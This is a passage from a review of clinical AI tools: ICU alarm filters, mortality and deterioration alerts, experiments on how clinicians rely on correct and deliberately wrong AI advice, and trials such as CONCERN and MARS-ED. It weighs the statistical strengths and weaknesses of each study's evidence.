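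Whoever gets the alert needs an agreed procedure that covers how soon to respond, what to check and whom to call. Ferreira and colleagues found that most programs combined procedures with training and new settings, so it is hard to tell how much the procedures contributed. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) is an interview with the chief nursing officer of a US nursing organization, who worries that hospitals give nurses tools that add to their work without solving a problem they have. He wants the nurses who will receive an alert to help decide how it is used, because they know what they are likely to be doing when it arrives.

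### Using AI to filter monitor alarms

AI can also reduce the number of monitor alarms. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a model to recognize false alarms for ventricular tachycardia. They used a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from ICU monitors in three US hospitals. Experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. The model uses the heart tracing and, where available, a pulse or blood pressure signal to estimate the probability that an alarm is genuine. The system then keeps the alarm, suppresses it or marks it for review.

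Syed and Yasaei required a suppression threshold to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms were genuine. For each of 59 possible thresholds, they counted the suppressed alarms in a separate sample and how many of these were genuine, then calculated an upper confidence limit for the genuine share. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so they divided the permitted 5% chance of error by 59. Among the thresholds that passed, they chose the one that suppressed the most false alarms.

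Researchers trained an alarm-suppression model three times and tested each version on 482 new alarms, of which 137 were genuine. On average, the model suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms (about 258) and 1.5% of the genuine ones (about 2). The worst version suppressed three genuine alarms. Because there were so few errors, 2 of 137 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

The 5% limit caps the share of suppressed alarms that can be genuine, so the system could stay within it and still suppress more than 5% of all genuine alarms. For example, if it suppressed 260 alarms, 13 of them could be genuine, which is 9.5% of the 137 genuine alarms. A second test pooled all 5,037 alarms and split them differently. Its results were weaker, with the system suppressing 57.3% of false alarms and 4.5% of genuine ones.

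The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent and come from the same distribution as future alarms, and neither assumption is quite true. The 5,037 alarms come from only 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one recording share a patient and a monitor. A second analysis allowed for this, though only approximately, and the same thresholds passed. The data don't identify patients, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. Alarms could also be distributed differently at a new hospital with other monitors or patients, and Syed and Yasaei didn't test on data from one.

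The limit holds for all alarms combined, but not for every group. In the pooled test, 7.5% of suppressed alarms were genuine when the pulse and pressure signals were both missing, compared with 2.9% when all signals were available. Alarms missing both signals were only 6% of the total, so a hospital could choose not to suppress them. Syed and Yasaei used stored recordings and say that the system isn't validated for bedside use.

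The performance of another recent filter depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) tested a model on 498 recordings of five kinds of rhythm alarm. At a threshold of 50%, it correctly rejected 85% of false alarms but missed 65 of the 158 true ones (41%). Ramachandran considers this performance insufficient for using the model on its own.

Even a very good filter for one alarm type may not make a unit much quieter. In the Swedish emergency departments, about 9% of alarms for abnormal vital signs were for ventricular tachycardia. If a filter suppressed 54% of those, as in the test on 482 alarms, vital-sign alarms would fall by about 5%. In the Philadelphia children's ICU, only 1 of 1,014 alarms was for a critical heart rhythm.

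Most alarm filters target invalid alarms rather than valid ones that need no action, according to *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 papers. Removing every invalid alarm from the Philadelphia ICU would leave three quarters of its alarms, and only 17% of those would be actionable.

Klopfenstein and colleagues want to train models on actionability instead, using a method that automatically labels alarms based on the treatments that followed. This could repeat a problem that affects mortality models. If tired staff ignore an alarm that needed treatment, the method labels it nonactionable, and a filter trained on that label would learn to suppress similar alarms. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by counting alarms as actionable if staff should have acted on them, but people had to review the video of every alarm.

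## Experiments and interviews on clinician trust

Clinicians use a model well if they follow it when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no output such as an alert, there are four possible combinations:

| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

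Following a model's wrong output makes a clinician's decision worse only if the clinician would have decided correctly without it. To find out what clinicians would have decided alone, researchers either ask for a decision before and after showing the output, or randomly choose which cases include it.

How often clinicians agree with a model does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and the clinicians in each of two units agree with it on 80 patients. In the first unit, they follow all 80 correct outputs and reject all 20 wrong ones, so every decision is right. In the second, they follow 60 correct outputs and all 20 wrong ones, so only 60 decisions are right, compared with 80 if they had always followed the model.

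Researchers still use clinicians' agreement with a system as evidence that it works. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a pilot of an alert about the risk of dying in hospital within 30 days, evaluated the model partly by how often hospital doctors agreed with it.

In a randomized trial in surgery, seeing a model's predictions increased clinicians' agreement with the model without clearly improving their accuracy. In *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), 89 anesthesia clinicians who supported operating rooms remotely assessed 5,071 patients from their records, with or without the model's predictions. Agreement with the model about the risk of death, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 with the predictions and 0.62 without. The AUROC of the clinicians' own predictions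 of death was 0.793 with the model and 0.780 without. Only 98 patients died within 30 days of surgery, so the results are compatible with an effect on AUROC between a loss of 0.07 and a gain of 0.10. For acute kidney injury, which was more common, the AUROC was 0.734 with the model and 0.688 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians did shift their predictions toward the model's. They may have had little to gain from the model if they already agreed with it about most patients.

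### Responses to wrong advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested over-reliance directly by planting errors in the advice they gave doctors. The experiment took place in a simulated ICU in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 ICU doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, first alone and then after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves, making four recommendations safe and two dangerously high or low. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

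| | Let it go ahead | Stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice (152 cases) | 108 (71%) | 44 (29%) |
| Unsafe advice (76 cases) | 13 (17%) | 63 (83%) |

Doctors let unsafe advice go ahead in 13 cases. In about seven of these, they also asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have caught the error. The other six cases (8%) had no safeguard.

The 29% probably overstates under-reliance, because safe advice isn't necessarily the best, and the doctors had prescribed widely different doses for the same patient before they saw the tool's advice. The 17% may understate over-reliance, because the planted errors were extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a pilot in which other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on live patients, which may have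 made them more cautious.

Colleagues can add to the pressure to follow a model's advice. Each doctor received unsafe advice in two cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from rejecting the unsafe advice to accepting it.

Clinicians can find a model's errors harder to reject when they are less obvious. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. According to the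 University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects held for any mix of standard and biased predictions, a model would lower accuracy overall once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. The experiment concerned diagnosis, and a biased mortality score might mislead staff more or less. But a hospital that looked only at the average effect of a mostly accurate model could miss serious harm to the patients the model misjudges.

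### Better predictions of death, same decisions

A clinician can accept a prediction without changing the patient's care. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 51 US cancer doctors and three written cases of advanced lung cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss wishes for future care. They answered again after seeing an estimate from an invented algorithm.

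An answer counted as accurate if it was within a third of the value from a published prognostic index, which the researchers had adjusted for newer treatments. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8% with the algorithm, but the wording mattered:

| What the algorithm's message contained | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No message | 54.9% |
| Comparison with the doctor's other patients | 56.8% |
| Life expectancy in months | 82.3% |
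| Both | 88.2% |

The algorithm's estimates came from the same index that defined the right answer, so doctors who copied a range in months were always scored as accurate. The experiment measured how readily doctors adopt a correct estimate, but it couldn't measure over-reliance because the algorithm was never wrong.

The doctors' decisions hardly changed. They had recommended a discussion of future care in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%, and after seeing the algorithm's estimates they changed 1.3% and 0.7% of these recommendations. Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have stuck to the answers they had just given. There was also little room for change for the patient with the worst prognosis, because 98% had already recommended the discussion and 94% palliative care. An accurate estimate for the patient with the best prognosis gave them no new reason to recommend either,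 although guidelines recommend both for all three patients. Treatment plans also stayed unchanged in MARS-ED, a trial of a mortality score in an emergency department.

The sample was small and not random. More than half of the doctors (27) were professional contacts of the lead researcher, and most of the others came through social media. Another 19 started the survey but didn't finish it. Cancer doctors also make these decisions over weeks, while an ICU team may have only hours.

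### Clinicians compared with models

A model can help even if it is no more accurate than the staff, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 20% of deaths. If their errors are independent, only 4% of deaths are missed by both. If they miss the same patients, the model catches none of the deaths the doctor misses. Comparing their AUROCs doesn't distinguish between these situations.

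Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, studied errors shared by clinicians and an AI system. The system, Decision2Care, chooses which of a patient's records to read and then estimates the risk of death. In this study, it made its estimates eight hours after patients arrived in an emergency department. Three ICU clinicians made their own predictions for 72 patients. The researchers chose the cases to include a higher proportion of system errors than usual, with 33 in which the system wrongly predicted whether the patient would survive to 90 days.

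At least two of the three clinicians were also wrong about 20 of these 33 patients, so a majority vote among the clinicians would have corrected 13 of the system's errors. The clinicians and the system will inevitably share some errors, because a patient with an unexpected outcome will mislead everyone who works from the same records. A nurse at the bedside, who can see how the patient looks and breathes, might make different errors.

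After making their own predictions, the clinicians reviewed the system's predictions and rated them at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84%). The 33 wrong predictions accounted for 99 of the reviews. Even if all 34 unfavorable ratings were among those 99, the clinicians rated wrong predictions as defensible at least 65 times. These ratings don't necessarily show poor judgment, because a reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong for one patient. But a clinician who checks whether a prediction looks plausible will miss many of the errors.

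When Bao and colleagues weighted the results to represent all patients, the system's AUROC for death within 90 days was 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the three clinicians. The median time per patient was 3.4 minutes for the clinicians and 2.2 seconds for the system. In a 20-bed unit, a clinician would need more than an hour to estimate every patient's risk once, so a model that predicts only as well as clinicians could still be useful for updating the estimates frequently.

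*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an ICU mortality score as an aid. Four clinicians read 20 randomly chosen Boston ICU cases and predicted four outcomes, including whether the patient would die in hospital. They revised their answers after seeing the model's probabilities. Their initial answers were better than the model's in 2 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 9. Their revised answers were better than the model's in 6 and worse in 5. Their average Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rose by 12%.

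These results are too uncertain to guide a hospital. About 15% of patients in the full dataset died in hospital, so a sample of 20 would include about three deaths. Changing the answer for one of those three patients would change a clinician's sensitivity by about 33 percentage points. The clinicians also saw each case twice, and the second look might have improved their answers even without the model. Neither the clinicians nor the model was given the patient's medications, which an ICU doctor would normally consider.

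A study in Bern by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared ICU clinicians with models that predict failure of the circulation or lungs. In early results, reported in *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, the models did notably better than the clinicians. The researchers conclude that the models can complement clinical judgment, but their summary doesn't include figures or how often the models and clinicians made the same mistakes.

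The definitions of organ failure may favor the models over clinicians. Noori and colleagues explain that the Bern system counts respiratory failure when the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient inhales, falls below 150 millimeters of mercury. The models learned such cutoffs from more than 55,000 patients. A doctor may correctly expect a patient's breathing to get worse but misjudge whether the ratio will fall below 150. Drug treatment counts toward circulatory failure, so a clinician predicting it is also predicting how the team will treat the patient.

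Outside the ICU, *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared a model with 74 cancer doctors in predicting whether each of 2,041 patients would die within three months. The model did significantly better overall and for breast and digestive cancers, but not for lung cancer, cancers of the urinary and genital organs, or rare cancers.

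### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Many developers add an explanation to a score so that clinicians can tell when it is wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With the biased model, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians had to recognize that these were irrelevant. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points with the heatmap, compared with 11.3 without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

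For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 ICU doctors who were available and willing to take part. The doctors used a computer to prescribe fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For some patients, they saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the doses an AI system suggested, or the AI's suggested doses with the five patient features that most influenced the suggestion.

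The AI suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour, or 85 when they came with an explanation. The shift in the dose of the blood-pressure drug was the same with or without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Nobody knows the ideal doses for these patients, so the experiment measured influence and couldn't show whether the prescriptions improved.

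Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation may therefore learn whether they like it but not whether it affects their decisions. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. That could be a reason to distrust the model, or the model could have found a pattern doctors don't know about.

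Eye tracking suggests why explanations may fail to prevent errors. Festor and colleagues obtained usable recordings from 19 of their 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognized a bad dose from their own knowledge of the patient and the drug. This would be harder with a mortality score, because doctors have no standard range to check a patient's predicted risk against.

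*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, cites a similar result from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Explanations can still increase trust. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023), explanations generally made ICU clinicians more confident in an AI system's treatment advice. Greater confidence helps if the advice is good, but makes over-reliance more likely if the explanations don't also help clinicians spot errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which good and poor explanations increased an AI system's influence by similar amounts.

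Showing staff how uncertain each score is might work better, because they could see which scores to check, but there is less evidence about this. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors single doses with no range, and suggest that the doctors might have followed the advice more closely if they had known how certain it was. Parikh and colleagues gave life expectancy as a range, such as 18 to 24 months, but didn't compare this with giving a single number.

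Bao and colleagues tested whether their system's confidence could identify its wrong diagnoses. The system diagnosed 546 emergency patients and flagged about half for clinician review. The flagged cases included 67 of its 71 errors. It reported high confidence in the other four wrong diagnoses, each of which depended on one imaging report. Staff who had learned that high confidence usually means a correct answer might be especially likely to miss such errors. This test also concerned diagnosis, and no clinician saw the confidence while making decisions. For a mortality score, a warning that the latest lactate is 22 hours old might be more useful than a margin of error, because the nurse would know what to do next.

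### Accounts from clinicians

Interviews can explain behavior that counting accepted and rejected outputs can't. Sivaraman and colleagues observed and questioned 24 ICU clinicians as they made decisions about real sepsis cases with treatment advice from an AI system. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might increase a drug dose as advised but wait an hour before giving more fluid.

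Clinicians could respond to a mortality alert in the same way. A doctor who thinks the alert overstates the risk might order a new lactate test but postpone calling the family. The two-by-two table has no cell for this response, and a log could record it as either acceptance or rejection. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking which actions the clinician took and whether each was appropriate.

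Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed clinicians who used a machine learning system for sepsis in their daily work. The clinicians saw the system as a partner rather than a substitute for their own judgment. They came to trust it through experience and the endorsement of experts, without a deep understanding of machine learning. This may be another reason why explanations had little effect in the experiments, which gave clinicians less than an hour with an unfamiliar tool. The research team included a member of Bayesian Health, a company that sells such systems, so independent interviews would be valuable.

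How researchers choose participants limits what interview studies can show. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, deliberately selected resident doctors and nurses who had recently dealt with Epic's sepsis alerts, and kept interviewing until further interviews added little. This is a good way to collect a range of experiences, but it can't show how common each one is. It may also miss staff who have stopped paying attention to the alerts.

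Staff's trust in an AI tool matters less if they aren't free to disagree with it. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who can't find anyone with the power to override a shift-scheduling system's decision. The report draws on focus groups, a workshop, and industry and news sources. It documents nurses' concerns but doesn't measure how often they can override a clinical alert.

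A nurse who thinks a mortality alert is wrong may still call a doctor because the hospital requires it, or because ignoring the alert would be hard to defend if it turned out to be correct. The log would record that the nurse followed the model, even though the nurse didn't trust it. In that case, more training about the model would not change the nurse's behavior, but a rule that let the nurse dismiss an alert and record a reason might.

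### Reassurance and loss of skill

Over-reliance can also mean trusting a low score. Suppose a nurse is worried about a patient, sees a predicted risk of 2%, and decides not to call the doctor. If the patient then deteriorates, a study that reviews only alerts will miss the error, because the low score did not trigger one.

At the higher alert threshold in Mannheim, the model missed 25 of 45 deaths. If the absence of an alert led staff to overlook three of these patients whom they would otherwise have saved, the alerts would have to save three of the other 20 to offset those deaths. Bias could concentrate this harm in one group. The University of Michigan article gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that women have a low risk, and its predictions could then reassure the next doctor.

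The London simulation offers only indirect evidence, because safe advice about a dose isn't the same as a low risk of death. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 36% after seeing safe advice and 57% after seeing unsafe advice. The difference between 40% and 36% could be due to chance. A direct test would show clinicians the same worrying patient with either a falsely low score or no score, and compare how many in each group call for help.

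Staff might also lose skill if they stop estimating risk themselves. Festor and colleagues mention this concern but didn't measure it, and an hour-long experiment can't. For a small random sample of patients each month, a unit could ask staff for their own estimate before showing them the score, then check whether their unaided accuracy fell over several years. The same records would show whether staff moved their estimates toward the model's when it was right or when it was wrong. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the possibility that people who commit to an estimate will be less willing to change it.

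### From a vignette to a busy unit

A written case presents all the relevant facts together and asks for one decision, whereas an ICU nurse may see an alert while preparing drugs for another patient, and some of the facts may be missing or out of date. The London simulation was more realistic, but the doctors had no time pressure and no other patients. They also couldn't change sedation or antibiotics, or see how a patient responded to the dose they had chosen.

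People may also behave differently when they know they are being studied. Parikh and colleagues note that the doctors in their study recommended palliative care and discussions of future care more often than doctors do in practice. Participants in a study of AI may examine its advice more carefully than they would on a night shift, so experiments could underestimate over-reliance. Experiments could also overestimate it, because a clinician with a real patient can repeat a test, ask a colleague or wait to see what happens.

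The mix of right and wrong advice was also unrealistic. Two thirds of the advice in the London simulation was safe, while only 4% of the live alerts in Philadelphia were correct. Staff who receive mostly false alerts may develop alarm fatigue, and staff whose tool is almost always right may stop checking it, but six patients are too few for either habit to form.

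## Trials and before-and-after studies of patient outcomes

Experiments with written cases can show whether a score changes clinicians' decisions, but to find out whether fewer patients die, researchers have to use a system in real units and compare patients' outcomes. In *Prospective evaluation of a machine learning-based clinical decision support system (ViSIG)* (2024), Kramer, LaFonte and colleagues call such evaluations "almost non-existent" for ICU decision support. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho searched for randomized trials up to November 2025 and found ten in adult ICUs, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI systems and five tested other computerized decision support.

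In eight of the ten trials, at least one process measure improved, such as how early staff recognized deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. This is a low standard, because a trial that compares five unrelated measures has about a 23% chance of at least one statistically significant difference even if the system has no effect.

Only two trials reported fewer deaths. According to Munoz and colleagues, one tested a sepsis prediction model and the other tested a machine learning early-warning system. These descriptions fit a small trial in San Francisco and a large one called CONCERN, although most of CONCERN's units were ordinary wards.

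### A small sepsis trial in two ICUs

From December 2016 to February 2017, two San Francisco ICUs with 32 beds tested a model that predicts severe sepsis. A computer randomly assigned 142 patients to two groups, and the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector monitored both. For the 67 patients in the alert group, the charge nurse also got a phone call when the model's score passed 80 out of 100, and then followed the hospital's usual steps for suspected sepsis.

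Six of the 67 patients in the alert group died in hospital (9.0%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). Patients in the alert group also received antibiotics an average of 2.8 hours earlier.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these percentages. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement and give half the p-value of the usual two-sided test. Their p-value for deaths was 0.018, so a two-sided test gives about 0.04. One more death in the alert group would have raised that above 0.05. Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, fell from 13.0 to 10.3 days, but this difference isn't significant on a two-sided test.

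Among patients with no diagnosis code for sepsis, deaths were also less common in the alert group. The published percentages imply that 3 of 45 died in that group and 8 of 55 in the other. Perhaps the alerts led to treatment that stopped some of these patients from developing sepsis, or healthier patients may have ended up in the alert group by chance. Two of the researchers worked for the company that made the model. The result justified a larger trial, but it doesn't give hospitals good reason to expect an alert to cut deaths by more than half.

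### CONCERN, a trial in wards and ICUs

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a model that uses nurses' record-keeping as a sign of worry. A nurse who is concerned about a patient takes more measurements and writes more notes than hospital policy requires. The model uses these patterns to estimate every hour whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon on their electronic patient list. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to deterioration. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the purpose is to make nurses' instincts visible to the whole team.

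The trial took place in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. A computer randomly chose 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue without it. Rossetti and colleagues counted 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays in the icon group and 265 among 27,869 stays in the other group. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the hazard of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Hospital stays averaged 6.6 days in the icon group and 7.2 days in the other group.

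This is the largest trial here to report fewer deaths, but it didn't count every death. The analysis followed each patient only until sepsis, cardiac arrest, an unexpected transfer to an ICU, or death, whichever came first. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to an ICU and died there a week later counted as a transfer. Such transfers were more common in the icon group (505 compared with 377, a 25% higher hazard after adjustment), so some deaths may have gone uncounted.

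The extra transfers can't explain the whole difference in deaths. The icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers at the other group's rates. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, more than half of the difference would remain.

Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before their first event, and the effect of this exclusion is harder to assess. Such orders precede many hospital deaths. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss resuscitation earlier, the patient might have agreed to an order and been excluded from the analysis before dying. Counted deaths would then fall even if nobody lived longer. Comparing deaths among all patients, with and without these orders, would show whether this happened.

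Patients also moved between units during their stay, and the analysis counted them in the group of their current unit. Nine of the units with the icon and 12 of those without it were ICUs. This difference probably made the raw death rates look more favorable to the icon, although the adjusted figure accounted for time in the ICU.

The main results combine wards and ICUs, so they don't show whether the icon saved lives in the ICUs. The effect may well be smaller there, because ICU nurses record vital signs often for every patient, so extra measurements may be a weaker sign that a nurse is worried. Patients already in an ICU also can't benefit from a transfer to intensive care, which became more common with the icon.

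### Mortality scores in an emergency department and in hospital patients

Two other randomized trials tested models that predict death itself, with opposite results.

MARS-ED took place in the emergency department of a university hospital in Maastricht, the Netherlands. It tested RISKINDEX, a score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the trial included 1,303 patients under the care of internal medicine specialists. Doctors examined each patient and made a preliminary plan, then saw the score for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

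The score predicted death better than the doctors did. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers about how worried they were, how severe the illness was, and whether the patient's death would surprise them. The score's AUROC was lower than the 0.88 to 0.98 that the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, reports from earlier tests at three other hospitals, but still good. But doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Forty-five patients died in each group.

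The score was higher than the doctors expected in 26.6% of cases, or about 170 patients if that share applies to the whole group. The doctors seem to have accepted that these patients were at higher risk without seeing a reason to treat them differently. The score didn't show what was wrong, and 62.5% of all patients in the trial were admitted to hospital anyway. The doctors may also have been reluctant to change a plan they had just made, as Parikh and colleagues suggested about the cancer doctors in their experiment.

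The trial had only 90 deaths, too few to measure an effect on mortality precisely. A simple calculation puts the effect between about 30% fewer deaths and 50% more. But if the score changed only one patient's treatment, it could have had little effect on mortality.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes the second trial. A model estimated the risk of death for 15,965 hospital patients using their electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The trial's 39 doctors received a report and a warning message when a patient in the alert group had a high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard of death was 17% lower in the alert group, with a confidence interval from 1% to 30%.

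The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard of death was 31% lower in the alert group than in the control group. This would be expected if the warnings worked, because the other patients didn't trigger any. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which suggests how the warnings might have helped.

Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 2.4% of the control group died of heart problems, compared with 0.2% of the alert group. This reduction of more than 90% looks too large, since few treatments work that well. The confidence interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction in hazard, so the true effect could be much smaller.

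A mortality alert in an ICU gives doctors less indication of where to start looking than the warning in the ECG trial, which came from a heart test. There is also less scope to move ICU patients to a higher level of care, whereas many of the patients in the trial could still be moved.

### Risk displays on a heart ward and in neonatal ICUs

In 2026, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark reported a trial at the University of Virginia that included 10,422 visits to an 85-bed ward for heart patients. The researchers randomly assigned clusters of patients to usual care or to a display of how each patient's risk was changing. The display uses live signals from bedside heart monitors, according to the trial protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021). Staff were trained to use the display but did not have to respond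 to it.

The display didn't improve the main outcome, which was time free of serious events such as death, cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to the ICU. Among patients who had an event, those in the display group had more event-free hours, but the difference could be due to chance. The model did pick out patients who needed more care. Those with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others.

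Staff undermined the comparison by moving 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to move into those beds. The analysis stopped following patients when they moved, so if a patient in a control bed got worse, moved to a display bed and then had a cardiac arrest, the arrest counted against neither group. This would make the control group look healthier than it was and could hide a benefit. The moves also suggest that staff valued the display, although that doesn't mean it helped patients.

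The same university led an earlier trial with a better result. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) describes this large randomized trial, published in 2011, in ICUs for newborn babies. The system scored heart-rate changes that can precede sepsis, and babies whose scores were monitored died less often. This is direct evidence that a predictive warning can save lives in an ICU. The benefit may not carry over to a general mortality score for adults, because the warning pointed to infection, which doctors can test for and treat with antibiotics, and because newborns can't report that they feel unwell.

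### A kidney alert that may have caused harm

Alerts can make care worse, although most studies of them look for a benefit. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six US hospitals. For about half of the patients, clinicians saw a pop-up about the injury with a set of suggested orders. A simple rule based on a blood test triggered the pop-up, so the trial didn't test AI.

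Overall, the pop-up made no clear difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others.

These two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and unusual results are more likely when researchers examine subgroups. The alert could also have done harm, for example by prompting unsuitable treatment or drawing attention away from a more urgent problem. Doctors at a smaller hospital may have fewer specialists to consult. The trial didn't establish the cause.

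A hospital that looked only at the overall result would have concluded that the alert was useless but safe. A mortality alert could do similar harm in an ICU if, for example, clinicians responded by giving up on a patient too early.

### Before-and-after studies

Many hospitals introduce a system without randomizing anyone and then compare outcomes with those from an earlier period. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 models for predicting deterioration that hospitals had tested or used on live data. Deaths in hospital fell after four of the models were introduced, but only one of these reductions was statistically significant.

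The review rated the risk of bias as moderate or serious for all five models it assessed for effects on mortality. None of the evaluations controlled for other changes that came with the alerts, such as special training and new treatment protocols, so any fall in deaths could be partly or entirely due to those changes.

Hospitals that had run both a silent trial and a small pilot before the full launch were more likely to have fewer deaths. The preparation may have helped, but hospitals with the money and staff for two preliminary studies may also provide better care in general.

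**CHARTwatch** monitors general medicine patients at a hospital in Toronto. It sends alerts to doctors and regular emails to nurses and the palliative care team. The hospital also set up a procedure for treating high-risk patients. In a 2024 evaluation, Verma and colleagues compared patients before and after its launch. Deaths among patients who weren't receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. Among specialty patients at the same hospital, who weren't monitored by the system, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%.

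The specialty patients make this a better comparison than most, because hospital-wide changes would have affected them too. The comparison suggests that deaths might have fallen somewhat without CHARTwatch. The main problem is that the system was in use during the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected different kinds of patients differently. The choice of outcome also matters, because if an email led the palliative care team to see a dying patient sooner, that death could have been excluded from the count, as may have happened in CONCERN.

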